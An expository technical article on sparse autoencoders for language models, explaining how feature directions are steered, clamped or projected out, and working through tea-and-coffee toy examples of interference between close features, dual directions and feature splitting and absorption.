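# Separating and independently steering similar features in sparse autoencoders

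## Features as directions, and how they are steered

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It represents each internal state of the model as a sum of a few features from a very large set, and many of those features match something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in computer code. Each feature has its own direction. Researchers can steer the model by pushing its state along that direction while it runs, which strengthens or weakens the matching concept in the output. Features whose directions lie close together usually have related meanings, and pushing along one direction also pushes partly along the other. Whether a researcher can steer one such feature without affecting its neighbour depends on the geometry of the directions, how the sparse autoencoder learned them, and what the rest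 of the model does with the altered state.

### The residual stream and its directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Because layers add to it rather than replace it, a change made in the middle of the model carries forward to every later layer. The list at one token and one layer is an activation, written x, and it is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. In Qwen3-8B, x has 4,096 entries. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) released sparse autoencoders for this model and six others.

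The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space grew out of work on word embeddings, where each word has a fixed vector. In the best-known example, cited in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had their own direction. If the idea holds, an activation containing several concepts is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present.

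Two invented features, tea and coffee, serve as a running example, with numbers that don't come from a real model. Each is represented by an arrow of length one. The tea arrow points due east, and the coffee arrow points about 53 degrees north of east, so it extends 0.6 of a unit along the tea arrow's direction and 0.8 of a unit north. The 0.6 is the cosine similarity, c, between the two features. For directions of length one, it is also the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Cosine similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones; 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees and 0.9 to about 26. Only the northward part of the coffee arrow distinguishes coffee from tea, and at a cosine similarity of 0.9 it would shrink from 0.8 to 0.44.

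### Superposition

A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model has to represent far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis proposes that the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only almost perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this effect in very small networks. They trained one to compress five input variables into two dimensions and then recover them. When the variables were nonzero most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. It also represented some of the others, at other angles, when the variables were rarely nonzero.

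When variables have overlapping directions, they interfere, so one active variable looks like slight activity in the others. This is tolerable when variables are rarely active, because two that overlap are seldom active together, and a nonlinear step afterwards can cut off small spurious readings. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), defines superposition as overlapping directions from which a single decoder can still recover every value to a stated accuracy.

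However, crowding alone forces very little overlap. The survey gives a classical lower bound, which states that among n unit directions in m dimensions, some pair must have an absolute cosine similarity of at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))). For 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the size of the Qwen3-8B dictionaries, the bound is about 0.015. If the directions were drawn at random, the closest pair would have a similarity of roughly 0.1. A similarity of 0.6 must therefore come from what the two features have in common or from how training builds the dictionary, rather than from crowding alone.

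Superposition became popular mainly as an explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and that explanation is now in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata blames architectural faults and weak tools for the mixed neurons of an early image model. He holds that most neurons in current language models are already legible. The companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describes neurons as sparse units whose behaviour a short description can capture. If this is right, it weakens the case for training sparse autoencoders at all. It matters much less for the problem of close directions, because measuring the angle between two directions in a dictionary doesn't require a theory of why neurons look mixed. Neurons can also look mixed when the directions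 are not close. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular directions sit at 45 degrees to the neurons, every neuron responds to both features although the overlap between them is zero.

### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows the list of directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns one from a large sample of activations, in three steps. The encoder compares the activation with an encoder direction $w_i$ for each feature and adds a bias:

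$$a_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$$

A sparsifying step σ then turns most of these scores into zeros, and what survives is the feature's activation:

$$z_i = \sigma(a_i)$$

The decoder rebuilds the activation from the surviving entries, using one decoder direction $d_i$ of length one for each feature and a constant vector $b_{dec}$:

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

The list of all the $z_i$ is the code, and the full set of the $d_i$ is the dictionary. In the original recipe, training minimises the average over the sample of

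$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty proportional to the total feature activation, which favours codes with few nonzero entries. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error.

Sparse autoencoders differ mainly in how they make the scores sparse. A ReLU autoencoder sets negative scores to zero and relies on the penalty for further sparsity. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest scores for each activation and sets the others to zero, so it doesn't need the penalty. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each feature, leaves scores above the threshold unchanged, and sets the rest to zero.

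The penalty used with ReLU biases the $z_i$ downwards even when the right features are active. In a TopK autoencoder, whether the tea feature stays active depends on how high the other features score, including the similar coffee feature.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, showed that the ReLU version works on a production model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three dictionaries on the middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Their penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making activations tiny and decoder vectors very long. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. No feature describes the sizeable remainder, $e = x - \hat{x}$.

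In the same work, Templeton and colleagues ranked features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Features close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature included ones for particular places in San Francisco, and other groups of nearby features also shared a meaning or context. The bridge feature responded weakly to other landmarks in the city. The researchers list several possible reasons, including interference from features that are not quite perpendicular, but do not determine the cause.

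A feature's encoder and decoder directions are separate learned parameters. The decoder direction $d_i$ is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction, and the encoder direction $w_i$ is the pattern that activates it. Some recipes initialize the two to be equal, but they can diverge during training. Features also need not match concepts one to one. A larger dictionary may split "tea" into narrower features, or a narrow feature may activate in place of the general one on some inputs, so finding the right feature to steer takes some care.

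### Three interventions

There are two common ways to find the feature for a concept. A contrastive search compares average feature activations on texts that show the concept with those on texts that do not, and picks the features with the largest difference. Automatic interpretation uses a language model to write a short description of a feature from the texts on which it is most active. Both methods can confuse similar features. For example, if the comparison texts for "tea" never mention coffee, a contrastive search may rank a feature for hot drinks in general first.

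The simplest intervention adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha d_i$$

A positive steering strength α amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The change made to the activation is the same whatever the activation already contains. The Qwen Team used this form of steering on a model that had drifted into Chinese while answering an English prompt. They ranked the features by activation, found a strongly active one for Chinese text, and suppressed it, which restored an English answer. In a second case, they activated a feature for classical Chinese, which moved a story in modern Chinese towards the literary style. Steering had the intended effect in both cases, but the team did not measure its effect on similar features. Steering a general Chinese feature, for example, might also affect a classical Chinese one.

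Alternatively, a researcher can set the feature's activation to a chosen value v, which interpretability researchers call clamping. With everything else in the activation left in place, including the remainder e, this amounts to

$$x' = x + (v - z_i) d_i$$

The size of the push now depends on the feature's activation, as computed by the encoder. If the activation is already v, the push is zero. Templeton and colleagues set v to a multiple of the feature's highest observed activation. At ten times the maximum of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. At three times the maximum of a feature for errors in code, it produced an error message for a correct program. At minus five times the maximum, it predicted the output of a faulty program as if it had no fault.

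The last of the three removes everything that lies along the direction:

$$x' = x - (d_i \cdot x) d_i$$

Projecting a direction out removes everything in the activation that lies along it, without using the encoder. When two features have similar directions, this can differ a good deal from clamping one of them to zero. Suppose an activation contains five units of coffee and no tea. If the encoder correctly outputs zero for tea, clamping tea to zero changes nothing. Projecting out the tea direction removes three units, because 0.6 of every unit of coffee lies along it.

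All three formulas change x by a multiple of $d_i$. They differ in how large the multiple is and what determines it, so changing the formula alone does not avoid affecting a neighbouring feature. Increasing the steering strength does not solve the problem either. On a benchmark that Shi and colleagues review, stronger steering steadily reduced how well the model followed instructions, for every method compared.

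### Reading and writing

Whether two close features can be separated has different answers for reading and for writing. Reading means working out how much of each feature, say tea and coffee, is in an activation that may contain either, both or neither. Writing means changing the activation so that the later parts of the model respond as though there were more tea, but respond to coffee exactly as before.

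For reading, suppose that the activation consists of amounts $z_j$ of the directions $d_j$ plus a remainder e. Following Shi and colleagues, and leaving out the bias, the score for feature i then splits into three parts:

$$w_i \cdot x = (w_i \cdot d_i) z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot d_j) z_j + w_i \cdot e$$

The first part is the signal, the second is interference from the other features, and the third comes from what the dictionary leaves out. The encoder direction $w_i$ can be trained to tilt away from the neighbour's decoder direction until $w_i \cdot d_j$ is small, without changing how close $d_i$ and $d_j$ are. The sparsifying step can then remove much of the remaining interference.

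When steering, the experimenter chooses what to add to the activation, but training has already fixed how later parts of the model respond. Let r be the direction along which some later part of the model detects coffee. This direction is usually unknown. Adding $\alpha d_{tea}$ to the activation changes the coffee reading by $\alpha (r \cdot d_{tea})$. If r is the coffee direction, the reading changes by α times c. If r tilts away from tea, as a good encoder direction would, the reading may hardly change. The cosine similarity of two decoder directions therefore does not by itself determine how much steering one feature disturbs the other.

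The survey by Shi and colleagues gives an extreme example of how much the tasks can differ. Two features share a single dimension in opposite directions, so the activation is +1 when only the first is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. A readout with a ReLU can take the positive part as the first feature and the negative part as the second. It fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0. If each feature is independently present 1% of the time, this readout recovers about 99% of each feature's variance, while a linear readout recovers at most 50%.

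In this example, the two features can be read almost perfectly but can't be steered independently. If the activation is −1, meaning the second feature is present, adding one unit of the first moves it to 0, which reads as neither feature being present. No choice of α can add the first feature while keeping the second, because no value in a single dimension represents both. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and the interference is rarely this severe. Still, a sparse autoencoder's ability to distinguish tea from coffee without error is not evidence that steering with its tea direction will leave the coffee feature unchanged.

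Sparse autoencoders are in practical use in 2026. *Qwen-Scope* offers them for steering, analysing benchmarks, sorting and generating data, and correcting faults during a model's later training. At the same time, researchers have become less hopeful of fully explaining how a model works. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year Anthropic's team has moved from decomposing models into interpretable parts towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

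## What pushing one direction does to its neighbour

Two directions in a plane are enough to work out how far steering one feature moves the reading of another. Let tea be feature 1, with decoder direction $d_1 = (1, 0)$, and let coffee be feature 2, a little closer to tea than before, with $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$. Both arrows still have length one, and their cosine similarity c is 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but any two directions in them span a single plane, so the same arithmetic applies.

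### One push, different readers

Steering tea with α = 5 adds (5, 0) to the activation. Suppose a later part of the model measures coffee by taking the activation's dot product with $d_2$. The result rises by αc, here 5 × 0.8 = 4, even though we added only tea. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) assumes that the model reads its features this way, and uses this assumption to derive a bound on the output error after steering.

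Now let the reader use a different vector:

$$w_2 = \frac{d_2 - c\,d_1}{1 - c^2}$$

Subtracting $c\,d_1$ removes the part of the coffee direction that lies along the tea direction. Dividing by $1 - c^2$ rescales the rest so that one unit of coffee still gives a reading of 1. With the numbers above, $w_2$ is (0, 1.67). Its dot product with $d_2$ is 1 and its dot product with $d_1$ is 0, which makes it the dual direction of coffee. Adding (5, 0) does not change the coffee reading.

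The interference from the same push, measured as the change in the coffee reading, is therefore 4 with one reader and 0 with the other. An intermediate reader, which subtracts half as much of the tea direction and is rescaled to give 1 for a unit of coffee, gives an interference of 2.9.

The direction that changes a feature can therefore differ from the direction used to read it. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, show this distinction for a feature with two values, such as whether a sentence is true. One vector runs from the activation of a sentence to that of its negation. Another is perpendicular to the boundary between true and false sentences. The two vectors point in the same direction unless the model represents some other feature in a direction that isn't perpendicular to truth. A sparse autoencoder can store both vectors for each feature,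 so *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats a feature as a pair of directions rather than as its decoder direction alone.

### Correcting the push

If the later layers do read coffee with $d_2$, a researcher can instead push with a vector that raises the dot product with $d_1$ by 1 and leaves the dot product with $d_2$ unchanged. The shortest such vector is (1, −1.33), the dual direction of tea, $w_1 = (d_1 - c\,d_2)/(1 - c^2)$. It adds 2.78 units of the tea direction and subtracts 2.22 units of the coffee direction.

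The formula fails only when $1 - c^2$ is zero, which happens when the two directions are parallel or exactly opposite. Any other pair can in principle be moved separately, however small the angle between them.

However, this correction introduces interference if the later layers already read tea and coffee along the dual directions. In that case, plain steering with $d_1$ causes no interference, while the "corrected" push (1, −1.33) raises the tea reading by 2.78 and lowers the coffee reading by 2.22. Coffee therefore falls by 0.8 for every unit that tea rises, which is as large as the interference the correction was meant to remove, with the opposite sign. A researcher who knows only the dictionary cannot tell which case applies. The push $p$ must satisfy $r_1 \cdot p = 1$ and $r_2 \cdot p = 0$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the directions along which the model actually reads tea and coffee.

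### What separation costs

Both dual directions have length $1/\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, which grows without limit as the features approach each other.

| Cosine similarity c | Angle | Length of a dual direction | Length of $d_1 - d_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 53° | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 37° | 1.67 | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 7.1 | 0.14 |

To raise the tea reading by the same amount as before while holding the coffee reading still, the corrected push must be 1.67 times as long at c = 0.8 and 7.1 times as long at c = 0.99. Steering pushes are often large already. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examines a Qwen model whose activations during text generation have an average length of about 840. A push of 1,000 along one decoder direction made them 1.57 times as long. Correcting a push of that size at c = 0.8 would lengthen it to 1,667, and adding the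 corrected push at right angles to an activation of average length would make the activation about 2.2 times as long. Activations of that size may lie well outside the range that the later layers received in training.

Readings along $w_2$ are noisier than readings along $d_2$. The remainder e, which the dictionary doesn't describe, also has a dot product with the reading direction. If e varies equally in all directions with standard deviation s, it adds an error of size s to a reading along $d_2$, but 1.67s to a reading along $w_2$. At c = 0.99, the error along $w_2$ is 7.1s. The same effect occurs in regression with two correlated predictors, where the variance of each estimate grows by a factor of $1/(1 - c^2)$, called the variance inflation factor.

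A dual reading is therefore not always the more accurate one. Reading coffee along $d_2$ gives an average squared error of $c^2\,\mathbb{E}[z_1^2] + s^2$, where the first term is interference from tea and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over tokens. Reading it along $w_2$ gives $s^2/(1 - c^2)$. The dual direction wins only if

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_1^2]} > \frac{s}{\sqrt{1 - c^2}}$$

If a tea feature is active on one token in a hundred, always at 10, its root mean square activation, the left-hand side, is 1. With noise of s = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.33 at c = 0.8, so the dual reading is better. At c = 0.99 the right-hand side is 1.42, so the plain dot product is better on average, though it is very inaccurate on the few tokens that mention tea. The most accurate linear reading uses a direction between the two. Training a model to predict text well therefore doesn't generally favour reading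 close features with exact dual directions.

The last column of the table covers raising one feature and lowering the other by the same amount. The push is $\alpha(d_1 - d_2)$, and its length per unit of α is $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$, which shrinks as c grows. At α = 5 and c = 0.8, the push is (1, −3). The dual readings change by 5 for tea and −5 for coffee, while the plain dot products change by only 1 and −1. At c = 0.99, replacing a unit of coffee with a unit of tea moves the activation by 0.14. An unexplained remainder with the same length and direction would change the dual readings by just as much as that replacement does.

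Raising both features together instead lengthens the combined push, to $\sqrt{2 + 2c}$ per unit of α, because their overlapping parts add. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports the length of the sum of three decoder directions as 1.91 for a set of overlapping features in Qwen and 1.72 for a nearly perpendicular set in Gemma, almost exactly the $\sqrt{3}$ expected for perpendicular unit vectors. Comparing single and joint steering at the same nominal α would therefore mix up the effect of the features with the effect of a longer push.

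### Suppression: clamping and projection

Suppression raises the same problem in a sharper form, because the usual methods disagree about how much to take away. Let the activation contain three units of tea and two of coffee:

$$x = 3d_1 + 2d_2 = (4.6,\ 1.2)$$

Clamping the tea feature to zero subtracts $3d_1$ and leaves $2d_2$, or (1.6, 1.2), which is what the activation would have been without tea. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) suppresses features this way.

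Projecting out $d_1$ instead subtracts 4.6 units, 3 from tea and 1.6 from the overlap with coffee, which leaves (0, 1.2).

| Reading | Before | After clamping tea to 0 | After projecting out $d_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with $d_1$ | 4.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Dot product with $d_2$ | 4.4 | 2 | 0.72 |
| Tea in code terms ($w_1 \cdot x$) | 3 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Coffee in code terms ($w_2 \cdot x$) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

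After projection, a later layer that reads coffee with $d_2$ gets 0.72, whereas two units of coffee alone would give 2, so most of the coffee appears to be lost. In the code, however, the coffee coefficient is unchanged and the tea coefficient has fallen below zero, to −1.6.

This error is easy to miss because the activations of a ReLU autoencoder cannot be negative. An encoder that used the dual directions would therefore output zero for tea and two for coffee after either operation. A researcher who checked the intervention by re-encoding the altered activation would see no difference between the two operations, although their results are 1.6 units apart.

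Projection's one advantage is that it guarantees a dot product of zero with $d_1$, whatever the encoder computed. Clamping leaves a dot product of 1.6 because the coffee direction lies partly along the tea direction. If later layers detect tea with $d_1$, they still detect some after clamping, the same amount as they would in a text about coffee alone.

Errors in the encoder also affect clamping. If a sparsity penalty has shrunk the tea activation from 3 to 2.4, clamping it to zero leaves 0.6 units behind. If the encoder direction were $d_1$, with no bias or threshold, the encoder would output 4.6, and clamping would be the same as projection. How much clamping changes a neighbour therefore depends on how close the encoder direction is to the dual direction.

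When we remove two features by projection, the result also depends on the order. Projecting out tea and then coffee turns x into (−0.58, 0.77), which again has a component along tea. Projecting out coffee first gives (0, −1.44). Subtracting $3d_1$ and $2d_2$ gives zero in either order.

### More than one neighbour

A feature in a large dictionary usually has several neighbours, and the two-direction formula then becomes a matrix formula. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions of the chosen features, and let $G = D^\top D$ be the table of their pairwise dot products, with ones on the diagonal and cosine similarities elsewhere. Adding amounts $\alpha_j$ of the directions $d_j$ changes the dot product with $d_i$ by $\sum_j G_{ij}\alpha_j$. Inverting G undoes this mixing. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, give the resulting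 dual directions as the columns of

$$W = D\,(D^\top D)^{-1}$$

For two features this reproduces the formulas above. Costa and Tolooshams also distinguish the table G from the table $W^\top D$, which uses the model's actual encoder. Only $W^\top D$ gives the change in the encoder's score for feature i when $d_j$ is added. Unlike G, it need not be symmetric, so steering tea may change the coffee score even if steering coffee does not change the tea score.

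When a feature has several neighbours, the length of its dual direction depends on all of them together. Let R² be the share of $d_i$'s squared length that combinations of the neighbours can reproduce. The dual direction has length $1/\sqrt{1 - R^2}$, and with a single neighbour R² is c². Ten neighbours that are perpendicular to one another, each with a cosine similarity of only 0.3 to the feature, reproduce 10 × 0.09 = 0.9 of the squared length. The dual direction is then 3.2 long, the same as for one neighbour at 0.95. If a feature and its ten neighbours all have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with one another, the length is 2.1, compared with 1.67 for a single pair. The increase is small because the neighbours mostly cover the same part of the feature. Checking only the nearest neighbour can therefore badly understate how hard a feature is to isolate.

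The dual directions also depend on which features are present. If a text contains tea but no coffee, nothing needs cancelling, and $d_1$ measures tea with the least noise. If it contains both, $w_1$ measures tea exactly. An autoencoder has one fixed encoder direction per feature, so it can only approximate the duals for all these sets, as Costa and Tolooshams point out. Encoder directions do seem to shift towards the duals, since *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that encoder and decoder directions differ more for features with closer neighbours.

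In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this algebra directly to steer a model, changing one dual coordinate at a time. For a pair of traits with a cosine similarity of 0.87, this only partly separated the effects on the model's answers.

### Where exact separation fails

The matrix G has an inverse only if the chosen directions are linearly independent, meaning that no direction is a combination of the others. Adding a third feature, cocoa, with $d_3 = (0.8, -0.6)$ breaks this condition. Any two of the three drinks can be separated, but coffee and cocoa add up to 1.6 times tea. Adding five units of tea is therefore the same change as adding about 3.1 units each of coffee and cocoa, so later layers can't respond differently to the two. A linear reader that gives 0 on coffee and on cocoa must also give 0 on tea.

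Correcting a push to protect one neighbour can increase the push's effect on another that the researcher left out of the calculation. One unit of plain tea steering raises the dot product with cocoa's direction, $d_3$, by 0.8. The push corrected for coffee, (1, −1.33), raises it by 1.6, twice as much.

The 65,536 decoder directions of a Qwen3-8B dictionary lie in 4,096 dimensions, so they cannot all be linearly independent. Shi and colleagues show that this kind of compression also limits how well features can be read out. If d uncorrelated features of equal variance share m dimensions, even the best linear readout has a total squared error of at least d − m times that variance. For this dictionary, that is about 94% of the total variance. Real features are far sparser than the calculation assumes, and the few hundred active on one token may well be independent. If they are, they can be separated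 exactly from each other, but exact separation across the whole dictionary is impossible.

A more practical obstacle is that nobody knows the reading directions, so researchers often estimate one by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from activations. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why a probe trained by logistic regression can be a poor guide to steering. When another feature's direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction, the probe tilts away from that feature, as a dual direction does. They compared the probe's direction with the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, which in their example keeps the truth direction. They scaled each push so that, as measured by the probe, it moved the average false statement to the average true one.

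In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference of averages achieved 77% of the shift needed to make the model treat false statements as true, while the logistic regression direction achieved 13%. Both directions were estimated from statements about cities and tested on Spanish–English translations. The tea and coffee example shows how such a gap can arise. A push along $w_1$ that raises its own reading by 1 has length 0.6 and raises the dot product with $d_1$ by only 0.36, whereas adding $d_1$ raises both readings by 1. If LLaMA-2-13B detected truth along the probe's direction, the two pushes would have had equal effects, so it evidently doesn't. In LLaMA-2-70B the gap nearly vanished, at 58% against 55%, so how one model detects a feature is weak evidence of how another does.

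A probe can also find directions that the model hardly uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that probes fitted by ordinary least squares, with no penalty on large weights, concentrate on directions along which activations barely vary. Swapping two inputs' activations along these directions does not change the output as the probe would predict. Adding a penalty removes the known reason for this failure but doesn't guarantee that the probe finds the directions the model uses.

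The algebra treats every reader as linear, but the layers of a language model are not linear. A reader with a threshold may give no response to a small push and a strong response to one twice as large. Most language models also rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer reads it. A push that makes the activation 1.57 times as long, as in the Qwen example, then shrinks every other reading by about 36%, even along a dual direction that the push itself leaves unchanged.

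The softmax, the model's last step, turns token scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so one token can gain only if others lose. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) gives an example in which adding a fixed vector to shift from male to female words also makes an unrelated word, "friend", more likely. The paper instead proposes dual steering, which works in a second coordinate system suited to the softmax. "Dual" here refers to that coordinate system, not to the dual directions above. The paper proves that, for a given change in the target concept, dual steering changes the unrelated probabilities as little as possible, though they may still change.

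## Why sparse autoencoders contain close directions

Two feature directions in a trained sparse autoencoder may be close because the model represents two related concepts in similar ways, or because the autoencoder has split one concept into several features. For a given angle between the directions, the math of steering along them and reading their activations is the same in both cases. But if the two features are parts of one concept, they may not have separate effects.

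### How much closeness crowding requires

Crowding alone forces very little overlap, as the lower bound on the closest pair showed for Qwen3-8B. That bound follows from a limit on the average over all pairs of directions, known as the Welch bound. Let G again be the table of dot products between n unit directions in m dimensions. Its diagonal entries are ones, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero because the directions span at most m dimensions. The squared entries of G have the same total as the squared eigenvalues. That total is smallest when all m eigenvalues equal n/m, which makes it n²/m. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) other entries gives

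$$\text{average of } c^2 \;\ge\; \frac{n^2/m - n}{n(n-1)} = \frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}$$

Activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, have 2,304 entries. For a dictionary of 65,536 features, the right-hand side is 0.00042, so the root-mean-square cosine similarity can be as low as about 0.02. If the directions were drawn at random, it would be almost the same, and a typical feature's nearest neighbour would have a similarity of about 0.09.

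A low average doesn't rule out close pairs, because there are so many pairs. Adding ten neighbours at a similarity of 0.6 to every feature would raise the root mean square only from 0.0205 to 0.0218. Nearest-neighbour similarities are more informative. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports them for several public dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They were well above those of random directions, though few were extremely high. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 features with a neighbour above 0.97. In the one dictionary where Michaud et al. examined these features, every such neighbour was dead, meaning that it never activated in over 250 million tokens.

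### Concepts that occur together

Tea and coffee often appear in the same texts, and this kind of correlation affects where a network places its directions. Elhage and colleagues studied this in small networks by pairing input variables so that both were zero or nonzero together, but their sizes were unrelated. With two pairs in two dimensions, the network put the members of each pair at right angles. With three pairs, it could not do this and put the members of each pair side by side. When the variables were nonzero on more than about 5% of inputs, the network began to merge pairs, keeping one direction for the sum of the two variables and dropping their difference. Variables that were never nonzero together tended to take opposite directions.

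Overlap probably does less harm between variables that occur together. If coffee is present, tea is likely to be present too, so when coffee slightly raises the tea reading, the error shifts the reading toward what is probably true.

But these networks gave correlated variables close directions only when they couldn't make them perpendicular. In a larger test, with two sets of ten correlated variables in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular. A model with 2,304 dimensions has room to do the same for concepts that often appear in the same text. If large models behave like these tiny ones, correlation alone should rarely give two concepts directions with a similarity of 0.8. Elhage and colleagues are unsure how much of their results carries over to real networks.

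A dictionary can also merge correlated concepts that the model represents separately. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained autoencoders on a Gemini embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, a single feature responded to the word "transform", the Transformers franchise, electrical transformers and mathematical transformations. A dictionary of 131,072 features had separate features for these. The merged feature's direction lies partly along the direction of each separate feature.

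### Features that share a part

Sparsity can create close directions even when the model's own directions are perpendicular. Suppose that an activation about green tea contains two units of a general tea direction and one unit of a direction for that variety, and that black tea works the same way with a variety direction of its own. All three directions are perpendicular. A dictionary with one feature per direction needs two active features for each text, with activations of 2 and 1. A dictionary with one feature for green tea as a whole and another for black tea as a whole needs only one, with an activation of √5, or 2.24. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly, but the second pays a penalty of 2.24 instead of 3. Its two directions have the tea part in common, so their cosine similarity is

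$$c = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + b^2} = \frac{4}{4 + 1} = 0.8$$

where a is the amount of the shared part and b the amount of each feature's own part.

This is one way feature splitting arises, where several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one feature of a smaller dictionary. Bussmann and Leask's *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* describes a case in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The single weekday feature in a dictionary of 768 features is replaced by features for individual days in a dictionary of 49,152, and the original weekday direction lies close to their average.

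Split features are not always close to each other. If k split features are spaced evenly around the old direction, each with a similarity of p to it, any two have a similarity of (kp² − 1)/(k − 1). At p = 0.9, this is 0.62 for two features and 0.78 for seven. At p = 0.7, it is 0.41 for seven features, while two features would be almost perpendicular.

How much of a larger dictionary consists of such refinements? Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, answer this by stitching, which means inserting features from one dictionary into another and measuring the reconstruction error. If an inserted feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks, the error falls. If it repeats something, the error usually rises, because the reconstruction now counts the same content twice. Bussmann and Leask inserted each feature of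 a 1,536-feature GPT-2 dictionary into a 768-feature one:

| Closest match in the smaller dictionary | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 |
| Similarity above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

So more than half of the larger dictionary's features had a close counterpart in the smaller one, and most of those features added nothing new. The 0.7 threshold is rough, however. Nearly a third of the features above it still reduced the error, and Leask and colleagues chose 0.4 for two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries.

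Some features of the larger dictionaries were close to several features of the smaller one, which suggests that they combine those features instead of splitting one of them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can learn one feature for each colour and shape and use two per object, while a larger one can learn all nine combinations, such as "blue square", and use one per object. If colour and shape contribute equally, blue square has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the four combinations that share its colour or shape, and 0 to the other four. The nine combinations are also linearly dependent. For example, blue square plus red circle equals blue circle plus red square. They span only five dimensions, so no correction to the steering push can separate all nine from one another.

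Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real dictionary by training a second sparse autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 directions and used about four of them to rebuild each feature. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A feature for another German physicist would presumably share several of these directions and therefore lie close to Einstein's.

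The meta-SAE accounted for 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so these decompositions miss almost half of what distinguishes the features. In another test, GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a feature's parts and had to pick the matching feature out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 features, against 20% by chance. The four wrong options were random features, so a rough match of topic would often have been enough. The results show that many features have nameable parts, but not that the model uses those parts.

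### When one concept implies another

Every occurrence of the word "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that a sparsity penalty then rewards feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Let g be the direction of the general concept and s the direction of the specific one, perpendicular and of length one. Every relevant activation is either g alone or g + s. The proof considers a family of autoencoders with a parameter δ between 0 and 1:

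| Feature | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General | g − δs | g |
| Specific | s | s + δg |

When the activation is g alone, the general feature has an activation of 1 and the specific feature 0, and the decoder returns g. When the activation is g + s, the general feature has an activation of 1 − δ and the specific feature 1, so the decoder returns (1 − δ)g + (s + δg) = g + s. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the total activation on g + s is 2 − δ, so raising δ lowers the penalty as long as the two concepts sometimes occur together. At δ = 1, the general feature is inactive whenever the specific one is active.

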